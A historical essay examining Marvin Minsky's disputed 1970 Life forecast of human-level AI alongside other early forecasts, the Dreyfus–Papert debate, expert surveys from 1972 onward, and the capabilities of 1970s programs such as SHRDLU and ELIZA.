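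Sources that report McCarthy directly give his range as five to 500 years. He was still using those numbers years later in a set of slides, where he answered the question of when human-level AI would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Minsky, when quoting him, gave the numbers as four and 400. He was probably repeating a friend's line from memory, and he could easily have been wrong about when he first heard it.

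This does not prove that he was wrong. A remark can circulate in a laboratory for years before a journalist prints it, and Muehlhauser accepts that both men may have thought this way in 1970. But nothing from that time supports Minsky's account, and his own textbook is evidence against it.

Other recollections don't settle the matter. Minsky said in an interview for Web of Stories that Stanley Kubrick, while preparing *2001*, had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by that year. Minsky remembered answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying. The film came out in 1968, so he would have expressed this doubt at about the time he published the opposite view in his textbook. He also told the story after 2001, when he knew how things had turned out. Stork's memorial to Minsky describes him as having "expected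 rapid and broad progress" towards computers with reason and common sense, which fits the signed forecasts better. But Stork placed the conversations for his book around 1999, two years after it was published, so his memory also calls for some caution.

Minsky remembered his views poorly 27 years later, but this does little to weaken his denial, which he made when the conversation with Darrach was still recent.

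### Accurate, distorted or invented

Minsky plausibly did say something close to what *Life* printed. The passages on self-education and on the spiral resemble his 1966 argument in *Scientific American* about programs that improve themselves, and he had been saying in public since 1961 that machines might surpass people. A reporter who didn't know his views would have been unlikely to invent a quotation that fitted them so well.

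Minsky's 1966 article only partly resembles the *Life* forecast. In the article, programs reach and pass the human level by improving themselves, whereas in *Life* the machine first equals an average person and then begins to educate itself. More importantly, the article sets no date, so it doesn't support the forecast of three to eight years. The British mathematician I. J. Good had also been publishing on runaway improvement since 1959, so Darrach could have taken the idea from Good or from Minsky's article without hearing it from Minsky himself.

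Darrach's check with other researchers is better evidence for the dates. If he really asked people in the field about a timetable of three to eight years and told them it was Minsky's, he had the figure before he wrote the article. If he had made it up, he would have been spreading a false story among Minsky's own colleagues, any of whom might have mentioned it to Minsky. But we know about the check only from Darrach, who named none of the researchers. Since he invented the robot's trip down the corridor, he could have invented the check too.

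Minsky may also have said it without quite meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026), a science journalist, describes visiting him at the AI Lab in 1993. Beforehand, a former associate of Minsky's pleaded with Horgan not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate wanted Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark, and to use it only if Minsky said it three times. The associate is anonymous and was speaking 23 years after the *Life* article, so this is evidence only of Minsky's reputation as a talker. It does fit the line about pets, where Minsky sounds as if he was enjoying himself. If the forecast was a similar provocation, Darrach could have quoted Minsky accurately but been completely wrong about his "quiet certitude".

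If the quotation is accurate and Minsky meant it seriously, he cut his forecast for human-level AI from as much as a generation to at most eight years, shortly after starting a two-year project on nursery rhymes. He then immediately and falsely denied the quotation in writing. This is possible, but the only evidence for it comes from a reporter whom another person he wrote about accused of making things up.

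The theory that Darrach simply invented the forecast also has problems. He quoted Minsky at length on subjects Minsky is known to have thought about, and no one seems to have claimed that the two men never met. The strongest evidence for invention is Minsky's phrase "made up", but in the same interview he also gave a doubtful account of what he used to believe.

Darrach most likely distorted a real conversation, which would not have required much dishonesty. Minsky could have said, for example, that it might take three to eight years to build such a machine if somebody first worked out how to represent common sense. By dropping the "if" clause and changing "might" to "will", Darrach could have printed a forecast that used mostly Minsky's words but that Minsky would rightly deny having made. Darrach could also have combined dates from one part of the conversation with a mention of the average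 human being from another. Raphael's complaint about quotations taken out of context describes this kind of distortion.

This conclusion is tentative, and a copy of the rebuttal could overturn it. It still supports treating the *Life* forecast as fair evidence that Minsky talked to reporters about machines that would overtake people, but as poor evidence that he expected one by 1978. His accuracy as a forecaster should not be judged on the quotation as if he had written it himself.

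### How the denial dropped out

The quotation still circulates without Minsky's denial, although McCorduck and Crevier both reported the denial in well-known histories. Muehlhauser's 2016 study, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, brings their accounts together with Minsky's 1997 interview. The study is still free to read online from its publisher, now called Coefficient Giving.

One example is *Boys Who Cried AI*, a website that catalogues failed predictions about artificial intelligence. In July 2026 its entry for Minsky included the first sentence of the *Life* quotation, the year 1970, a predicted arrival of 1978 and the status "closed". It attributed the failure to symbolic AI not scaling as expected, and cited an interview in *Life* as the source. The entry mentioned neither Darrach nor the denial, so a reader would take the sentence for Minsky's own published words.

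An undated instalment of *This week in The History of AI*, on the AI and society website AIWS.net, calls the forecast a "bold claim" that Minsky made when *Life* interviewed him. It does name Darrach, and it adds the remark about pets. It also calls the robot "Shakey the Dog", an error that is not in Darrach's article.

Even Muehlhauser's careful transcription changes the wording slightly, from the machine "will begin to educate itself" in *Life* to it "will be able to educate itself". In the original the machine starts at once, whereas in the transcription it only gains the ability.

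Writers who quote the forecast probably omit Minsky's denial because Crevier reported it in a separate sentence, and anyone who wants a short example of failed optimism can stop before reaching it. The shortened version is easy to find and to check against the original, because *Life* did print those words. A reader has to consult a history of the field to learn that Minsky disputed them, and would need a document that may no longer exist to learn what he wrote in reply.

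The usual shortened quotation also leaves out the five tests that define the machine and the colleagues who asked for 15 years instead. Both websites give only the sentence with the dates, so a reader cannot tell that, even in Darrach's account, other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was too short.

Minsky's 1967 forecast would have served nearly as well as the *Life* quotation in a list of failed predictions, and he published it under his own name rather than through a reporter. But "within a generation" and "substantially solved" need interpretation before anyone can say when the forecast expired, while "three to eight years" sets a clear deadline.

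## What colleagues, critics and surveys said

Minsky was among the most optimistic researchers in his field. A few colleagues gave dates for human-level AI as early as his, while others heard his case and were not convinced.

### Two doubters at the 1961 panel

John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, began his MIT lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers. When McCarthy attacked his view of the field, Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered him point by point. He responded to Minsky's bets on the IBM 704 by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He said people like to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. He called this "good clean fun" because it was the only way to give the future any variety, since only one future would come. Pierce made no forecast of his own that could be checked against later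 events.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave reasons for doubt in Greenberger's volume. He accepted that a computer can in principle imitate any machine, including the brain if the brain is one. But imitation is slow and requires an exact description of the machine, which nobody had for the brain. A computer of 1961 did one small operation at a time and failed if a single wire was wrong, whereas a brain does many things at once and tolerates a lot of damage. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very difficult to invent, although he expected much smaller components within a decade.

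Minsky also thought that ideas were scarcer than hardware. He hoped to find what was missing in better programs for the existing kind of machine, but Shannon thought a different kind of machine might be needed.

Shannon's colleague Ed Moore once drew a chart ranking scientists by how strongly they believed computers could think, and put Shannon slightly towards the believers' side. In 1963 Shannon predicted "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but wrote in the same article that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Muehlhauser, who quotes both statements, finds these expectations reasonable in hindsight. They also show that someone could admire the programs of the early 1960s without concluding that human-level AI was close.

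### The dates Simon and Good gave

Herbert Simon, who Minsky said shared his view, was at least as willing as Minsky to predict dates. The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted more dates than anyone else.

| Forecaster and year | What machines would do | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Become chess champion, prove an important theorem, write music that critics value, and supply the form of most psychological theories | By 1967 |
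| Simon, 1960 | Be capable of "any work that a man can do" | By 1980 |
| Good, 1959 | Serve as a "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| Good, 1962 | Set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | Far surpass any person in every intellectual activity | By the end of the century |
| Good, 1970 | The same | 1984 to 2004 |

None of Simon's four predictions for 1967 amounts to human-level AI. In the same talk he said that machines would be able to handle the whole range of problems that the human mind has tackled, but he gave the date only as "a visible future".

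Critics quote Simon's 1960 sentence more often, usually without the passage around it. Simon was discussing which jobs people would still have in 1980, and he expected them to keep rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

The context changes Simon's claim less than this suggests. Simon relied on the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which applies even when one party is better at everything. Suppose a machine can type 100 letters or mend two roofs in a day, and a person can type five letters or mend one roof. The machine is twenty times better at typing but only twice as good at roofing, so a firm with too few machines for all the work will use them for the letters and leave the roofs to people. Simon could therefore expect people to go on mending roofs and still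 mean, literally, that machines would be able to do it. His sentence doesn't forecast mass unemployment, and many specialised machines could satisfy it without any one of them having the range of an ordinary person. But it is still a very strong claim about what would be technically possible by 1980.

Good reasoned differently from the MIT group. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, unable to play checkers. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a genius's only slightly more than a baby's. He put the total at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His guess of 1978, also the last year of the window in *Life*, had been in print for eight years when Darrach wrote. By 1970, however, Good had moved his central date to 1994, fifteen years later than in his first forecast eleven years earlier, although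 his description of the machine had also changed.

J.C.R. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, was more cautious. In 1960 he reported that an Air Force study group expected it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He hoped that people and computers would work as partners in the meantime. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

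### Dreyfus's argument from inside MIT

The most substantial critique of these years was Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT but wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California where his brother worked with computers. According to Brey (2001), RAND had recruited him to evaluate its AI programme, led by Simon and Allen Newell, who vigorously criticised the paper.

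Dreyfus first reviewed the field's record and found dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. In pattern recognition he found not even early success. A chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and the latest chess program, by Burton Bloom at MIT, still played "a stupid game". In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program to prove theorems in geometry, claimed that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated language is.

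Dreyfus then argued that people succeed at such tasks without the kind of search that programs use. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because cues from the whole board draw attention to it. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness. People can also tell which features of a problem are essential before they begin to solve it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program appeared to do this only because they had sorted its operations into essential and inessential ones themselves.

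People also tolerate ambiguity, making the meaning of words only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation: the sentence "the box was in the pen," about a toy box that a child has been looking for. Readers immediately understand that "pen" means a playpen because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. Even a perfect dictionary and grammar would not be enough for a program to determine which pen was meant.

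Dreyfus thought that defending AI by saying people search unconsciously relied on an unproved assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, determinate steps. When Newell and Simon compared one of their programs with a person's spoken account of solving the same logic problem, they found five discrepancies, including a point where the person went back to correct an earlier step and the program did not. Dreyfus acknowledged that they noted these exceptions honestly, but objected that they still claimed to have a general framework for explaining problem solving.

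He argued that although a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, this did not show that the brain itself calculates. A liquid settling into equilibrium doesn't calculate the equations that describe it, and a brain need not either. Such a simulation was also impractical, because nobody knew the brain's equations or could have solved them in a reasonable time.

The last premise concerned information. A computer needs its facts stated explicitly, but Dreyfus thought the facts relevant to ordinary life were endless. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but in a particular race it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, and if it ignores some, it will occasionally miss the fact that decides the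 race. Language poses a similar problem, because each word's meaning depends on the context, which depends on the meanings of the other words. A program that must settle every meaning in advance would therefore reason in a circle.

Dreyfus concluded that intelligence is not a single scale along which machines can advance steadily. He thought computers would do well at logic and checkers, but that this was no more a step towards conversation than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. "The boundary is near", he wrote, and going beyond it would take "computers of an entirely different sort". In the meantime, he recommended systems in which people and computers shared the work.

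This was an attack on the weakest part of Minsky's case, the step from many narrow programs to a general one, two years before he wrote that a generation would be enough.

### Papert's reply

Papert answered Dreyfus for the AI Lab in a January 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which he marked as a draft. He defended Simon's honesty and called Dreyfus's discussion irresponsible. The tone is often contemptuous, but the memo contains several good arguments.

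The most embarrassing episode for Dreyfus concerned chess. He had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and it beat him soundly. SIGART's newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting. That is a fair account of the sentence, but it does not justify his inference from those programs' poor play that a limit was close.

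Papert also denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers, so he unsurprisingly found early successes and little afterwards. Dreyfus also judged each project by how intelligent its finished program seemed. Papert pointed out that aviation pioneers had built and flown whole aeroplanes, but later engineers could make fundamental contributions without being able to do either. An outsider might mistake this growing specialisation for a lack of progress.

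Part of the dispute between Dreyfus and Papert was about arithmetic. Dreyfus had attributed the success of checkers programs partly to their ability to explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With about seven legal moves in each position, twenty moves produce 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 80 million billion. A computer that examined a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant "twenty or fewer", but chess programs could do that too, so the supposed difference in kind between the two games would be only a difference in degree.

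He called another mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which was to conclude that no program can do something because one cannot imagine how it would work. He answered the argument that words and context each depend on the other with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Neither unknown can be settled before the other, yet any schoolchild can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. On the horse-racing example, he replied that people also miss the jockey's quarrel, and that Dreyfus was asking the machine for an infallibility no human gambler has.

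Papert conceded that resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text was a serious difficulty, and he could not show that a machine would recognise family resemblances as people do. He attributed much of the slow progress to shortages of money and talented people. He thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and operations on that knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and one programmer with limited access to a computer could not be expected to build it.

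That is a good reason not to infer much from small failures, but it applies equally to small successes, which were most of the evidence for Minsky's forecast. Papert gave no date for human-level AI in his main argument against Dreyfus, and that argument does not imply one as early as the 1990s.

### Which of their points held

Papert was right about chess and that a task can look impossible merely because nobody has found the method. Ordinary digital computers now translate prose, recognise faces and work out that a toy box "in the pen" is in a playpen, so he was also right that these tasks did not need a different sort of computer.

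Dreyfus was right that the successes of the early 1960s would not simply extend to everyday language and perception. He also identified the main obstacle, the huge stock of unstated background knowledge that people use. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading the paper he judged its criticisms largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He admitted he could not know whether he would have thought so in 1965.

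Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Some passages do read that way. But Dreyfus also stated plainly that certain kinds of intelligent activity had to wait for new machines, and he dismissed simulating the brain as hopeless in practice. In later work, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished AI that manipulated symbols by logic from AI that simulated interacting neurons and learned. The second approach is much closer to the systems that eventually succeeded, and to the machine Shannon had imagined in 1961. In 1965, Dreyfus had not yet separated his strong case against hand-written rules from his weak case against digital computers.

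Dreyfus deserves credit for the quality of his reasons, since pessimism alone was common. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961, argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found no answer in the book to the obvious objection that human brains are intelligent despite the theorem. Taube was as sceptical as Dreyfus, but his argument gave readers in 1961 little reason to expect human-level AI any later than they already did.

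Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a moral objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it troubled him that people took it seriously. He argued that a machine without a human life would have an alien kind of intelligence. More importantly, he thought people should not give computers certain work, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers could do it, so his objection applied whether or not the forecasts came true.

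### The survey of 1972

The people quoted so far were prominent, and most had a position to defend. The earliest evidence of ordinary opinion is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. He asked how long it would take to build computing systems with adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

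*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives different figures for the same poll: 0 per cent for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people mislabelled as percentages. Nineteen and 25 out of 60 are 32 and 42 per cent, which match Muehlhauser's percentages, although the figures for the earlier dates are off by one or two people. If so, about seven of the 67 did not answer this question.

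Minsky's 1967 forecast expired between 1992 and 1997. If the expectations of the survey's middle group were spread evenly over its thirty years, between a quarter and a third of the respondents expected human-level AI by then, and the median answer would fall around 2014. Minsky was more optimistic than most respondents, but his view was not eccentric.

The *Life* forecast of three to eight years was extreme even among people who worked on the subject, unless opinion had changed greatly in two years. According to Müller and Bostrom's figures, nobody chose five years and only one respondent chose ten. About a quarter expected success within twenty years, and Darrach's researchers who asked for 15 years belong with that group.

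It may have changed somewhat. By 1972 researchers had seen several projects disappoint, so the poll cannot show what they believed in 1961 or 1967. There are other limits:

- Michie published almost nothing about how he chose the 67 people or how many others declined.
- He apparently did not ask how confident they were. A respondent who picked "20 years" might have been nearly certain or might have thought it slightly likelier than the alternatives, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.
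- "More than 50 years" has no end, and an answer without an end cannot fail. The 27 per cent were wrong by 1992. The 32 per cent had until 2022, when systems still lacked much of what an ordinary adult can do. The other 42 per cent have not been wrong yet, but that is partly because of the option they chose.

Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. The worry that Darrach attributed to Minsky was thus fairly common in the field, though the timetable was unusual.

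### Why famous quotations are a poor sample

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question before 2005, so anyone judging forecasts from the intervening years has to rely on individual statements. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, started the best-known collection of these. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later published it. It contains 65 forecasts of human-level AI or something similar.

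Muehlhauser sorted the forecasts by origin. Only five are by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971. Eighteen come from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts 29 others, for a total of 75, but the 29 should probably be 19, because he also writes that the three named groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection.

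Five forecasts are far too few to measure the accuracy of early AI research, and they were not chosen at random. The people who built the collection included the forecasts they could easily find, and they moved in the same circles as many of the futurists in it. Muehlhauser came across several early forecasts that they had missed. The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

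The collection has a deeper bias that more searching could not have corrected, because researchers who expect human-level AI in twenty years have something to announce, while those who expect it in a century, or have no idea, usually write about something else. Later authors then prefer forecasts with a clear date that has passed. In the 1972 poll, for example, 27 per cent of respondents expected success within twenty years and nearly three quarters gave a later date. If only the 27 per cent had published, every forecast from that year would have failed by 1992, and a historian would conclude that the entire field had been wrong.

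The famous quotations are also not independent. Minsky and Simon knew each other's work and drew on the same programs, so two failed forecasts from them are not much more informative than one. Their statements are good evidence of what two leaders believed, but they cannot show how often AI researchers in general were wrong.

Broader claims about forecasters call for the same caution. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an earlier version of the MIRI collection, and Müller and Bostrom cite work by them and a colleague as support for saying that predictions about AI are often inaccurate. Müller and Bostrom add that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. Simon's forecast of twenty years, Good's first guess of twenty and Minsky's forecast of a generation fit this pattern. But the median answer was about 42 years in Michie's poll and 39 years in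 a small conference survey in 2011. The pattern may describe people who volunteer predictions better than people who answer questionnaires.

### What newer surveys can add

Later surveys improved on Michie's, though they have their own selection problems. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said in more than 50 years, and another 41 per cent said never. The remaining 19 per cent expected it within 50 years, compared with 59 per cent of Michie's respondents in 1972. This comparison exaggerates how far opinion had shifted, because "every aspect" is a demanding standard and Michie's published results have no category for "never".

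In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for a date at each of three levels of confidence, which Michie's poll had not done. They defined the target as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Forecasts in this form are harder to misrepresent, because someone who gave only a 10 per cent chance by 2022 clearly expected a longer wait.

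The survey results still depended on who replied. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and heard from 170. People who had attended conferences on general AI, a subject most AI researchers then avoided, made up a fifth of those invited but 42 per cent of those who answered. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, eight to ten years earlier than the medians of the other three groups.

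A survey in 2025 or 2026 is useful mainly for repeating an old question in the same words. If forecasters always put human-level AI about 25 years ahead, the median date for an even chance should have moved from 2040 to around 2051 by 2026. If the median has stayed near 2040 or moved earlier, respondents are not pushing the date back as time passes. The comparison requires similar respondents and the same definition, because a change in either could move the median by a decade without anyone changing their mind. The survey cannot show whether Minsky's contemporaries were good forecasters, and most of the dates it collects will still be in the future.

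## What machines could do when the forecast dates arrived

No machine had reached the predicted level by the leaders' deadlines. The table shows how the dated forecasts had fared as of October 2026, including a chess prediction from the *Life* article.

| Forecast | Signed or reported | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | Signed | To January 2016, if only Minsky's lifetime counts | Failed on that reading; still open if it covers everyone alive in 1961 |
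| McCarthy, 1963: a fully intelligent machine in ten years | Reported by Moravec, as a goal | To 1973 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: "few compartments of intellect" left to people alone | Signed | To between 1992 and 1997 | Failed |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970: the general intelligence of an average person | Reported; Minsky denied it | November 1973 to November 1978 | Failed |
| Unnamed researchers in *Life*, 1970: the same machine in 15 years | Reported | To November 1985 | Failed |
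| Darrach, 1970: chess programs "will probably master the masters" | Signed by Darrach | November 1974 to November 1975 | Failed |

Simon and Good did no better. The dates they gave for machines of general ability, from 1978 to 2004, passed in the same way.

### A summer for vision, two years for nursery rhymes

The laboratory also made plans with much shorter deadlines, two of which came due before any date in the table. In *The Summer Vision Project* (July 1966), Papert asked the AI group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name the objects. In July the programs would handle only balls, bricks and cylinders whose faces each had a uniform colour or texture, placed without overlap on a plain background. In August they would move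 on to batteries and cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

The July method was to find patches of constant colour or texture and describe their outlines. The end of a cylinder appears as a smooth convex shape. Its side appears as a shape with two straight, parallel edges, one edge that curves outwards and one that curves inwards. A program that found these two patches side by side could match them to a stored description of a cylinder. Writing on a cigarette pack makes this method harder to apply because each letter is a separate patch, and the program has to work out that thirty scattered patches belong to one face. The August objects therefore required new ideas as well as more descriptions.

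The team wrote at least some of the programs. Leslie Lamport, whose job was to keep track of the regions found so far, later listed a memo about his part, *Summer Vision Programs*, and commented that he had no memory of it. But the laboratory was still working on vision years later. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) described that work in detail and included some results from as late as February 1970. In January 1972, *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) named the "blocks world", a table of simple solid objects, as one of the laboratory's two main test environments. This later work on simple scenes makes it very unlikely that anyone had a program for cups and tools by the end of August 1966. It does not prove that the July programs failed, because researchers can have good reasons to return to simple scenes.

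Papert's memo asked for less than solving computer vision in one summer, which is how people often retell it, but he still badly underestimated the work. Four years later Darrach told *Life*'s readers that "a few equations" would be enough to make Shakey recognise a familiar face every time.

Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year project on nursery rhymes, which Darrach called a "crash attack" on the problem of learning. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain to the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

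This project probably led to Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972) asked how a person answers questions about children's stories. According to Minsky and Papert, the children's story was the laboratory's other main test environment in January 1972. The laboratory issued Charniak's report that December, about two years after Darrach's article, and MIT's record of the thesis lists Minsky as the adviser. No known document connects the thesis with the two-year plan by name, so the link is inferred from the date, the subject and the adviser.

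In one of Charniak's examples, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and says, "Those paints make your picture look funny." A child can infer that she says this because she hopes Jack will give up the paints, even though her motive isn't stated. To explain her remark, a program needs to know that people let go of things they think are no good, and that someone who wants a thing may criticise it for that reason. Charniak proposed a model that relates a story to such knowledge and tries to ask and answer important questions as it goes along. Much of his report is about how to organise the knowledge.

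Each subject also required different knowledge. *Infants in Children Stories* (1972), another laboratory memo, adopted Charniak's general model and proposed a system for stories about babies. Facts about paints and envy are little help in understanding a story about a crying baby. After two years, the laboratory understood much better why children's stories are hard, but it had no machine that could read and follow a book of them. The forecast was that machines would be able to read Shakespeare a year later.

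### What SHRDLU understood

The most impressive language program of the early 1970s also came from the AI Lab. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes SHRDLU, which held typed conversations about toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. It could move the objects with a robot arm, but the arm and the table were simulated and shown on a television screen. It usually answered in 10 to 15 seconds.

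At one point Winograd typed, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." SHRDLU chose between two possible meanings. The command could mean to put the pyramid that was on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto the block that was already in the box.

1. Its grammar routine read from the left and proposed "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object.
2. The word "the" implies that the speaker has a particular object in mind. Another routine therefore searched the program's list of facts about the scene for a blue pyramid standing on a block, and found none.
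3. The grammar routine dropped that grouping and took "the blue pyramid" alone as the object. It could then read "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.
4. A planning routine divided the command into smaller goals. To grasp the pyramid, for example, it had to check that the arm could move such an object, and put down anything else the hand was holding.
5. The arm moved the pyramid, and the program printed "OK".

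SHRDLU thus used a fact about the world to settle the meaning of a sentence. Bar-Hillel had said a translation program would need to do the same for the toy box in the pen, but SHRDLU could do it only for its own table. It also kept a record of its goals, so it could explain its actions. When Winograd kept asking why it had picked up a green pyramid, it gave three reasons in turn: to clear the top of a red cube, to use the cube in a stack, and because he had asked it to.

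The same conversation shows some of SHRDLU's limits. The program stopped at the word "steeple" until Winograd defined it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then built one. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it did not know. Its own procedures made such a stack impossible, but it had no way to inspect them, and there was no example on the table.

Winograd had chosen this small world because he thought it was "clearly folly" to try to give a program everything a person knows, and he hoped that a thorough treatment of a tiny subject would reveal how language works in general. Such a small artificial domain is called a microworld. Outside it, even the word "had" can be hard to interpret. In Winograd's example, "Mary had a little lamb, but I preferred the baked lobster", it means "ate".

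### The state of the art in 1978

In March 1974, four months into the window of the *Life* forecast, Winograd surveyed the field for an audience in Tokyo. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) described several other systems, each of which worked within a narrow range.

LUNAR answered geologists' questions about moon rocks. It could give the average concentration of aluminium in a certain type of rock to five decimal places, but it stored only a few kinds of facts about each sample. MARGIE, from Stanford, drew everyday conclusions from single sentences. If told that John gave Mary some aspirin, it might infer that Mary was sick. Bobrow's Student could solve a problem about "the number of customers Tom gets", but could not connect that phrase with "how many people buy things from Tom".

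Weizenbaum's ELIZA was the easiest program to overrate. It replied to any statement of the form "I am …" by asking "How long have you been …?" The reply to "I am very lonely" was therefore "How long have you been very lonely?", which sounds sympathetic, but "I am therefore I think" would get "How long have you been therefore you think". Winograd concluded that people read their own understanding into a program's replies.

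None of these systems could have passed the *Life* tests. To explain Shakespeare, a program would have had to handle thousands of words and situations that nobody had described to it. SHRDLU's arm was only a drawing, so it could not have greased a car. Winograd also told his audience that most researchers had stopped trying to build complete systems and were working on components for future ones.

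This changed little over the next four years. According to Crevier's history, which Muehlhauser quotes, the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. Nilsson, a scientist who worked on Shakey, later wrote that the field had turned during the decade from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems were so hard to build.

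Shannon's deadline had also passed. In 1961 he had doubted that ordinary computers were the right machines for the job, but *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a much more hopeful statement he made that year. He "confidently" expected the laboratories to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, so by 1976 at the latest.

### Why progress stalled

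Toy blocks can illustrate the first obstacle, the combinatorial explosion. If we ignore where each stack stands on the table, two different blocks can be arranged in three ways: side by side, A on B, or B on A. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, ten in about 59 million, and twenty in about 3.3 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a million arrangements a second would finish five blocks instantly and ten in a minute, but twenty would take it about ten million years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could check all the arrangements of only about two more blocks.

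A method can therefore work perfectly in a demonstration and be useless on a problem a few times larger. The usual remedy is to give the program knowledge that makes most of the search unnecessary. SHRDLU's procedure for clearing the top of a block checked whether the block supported anything, got rid of that object if it did, and checked again, without comparing millions of arrangements. But someone who knew the blocks world had to write the procedure, and it worked because only objects from a short list could be on top of a block.

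The knowledge needed outside a microworld has no obvious end, as Dreyfus had argued in 1965. Winograd gave the example of someone who says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" is the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know that nobody mends a bottle with tools, that people don't polish a table that has just broken, that a broken bottle spills, and that Coke harms a polished surface. The listener also has to assume that the two sentences are connected. Winograd admitted that his program's rules touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

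Minsky's 1967 forecast depended on the hope that many such pieces of knowledge would eventually add up. SIR, a program that Bertram Raphael wrote in Minsky's laboratory before he worked on Shakey, suggests why they didn't. It could conclude that a nostril is part of a professor from the facts that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, and a professor is a kind of teacher and so a person. But Winograd explained that when an answer combined different relations, such as "part of" and "is a kind of", SIR needed special code to handle their interaction. Ten relations form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If even a fraction of the pairs need their own code, each new relation takes more work to add than the one before.

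The other early programs had the same weakness in different forms. Student represented meaning as equations, which worked for calculating the number of Tom's customers but not for explaining Janet's motives. Such methods depended on the small worlds in which their designers had tested them. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this about Evans's program. They called analogy a vital part of thinking, but noted that the program handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience.

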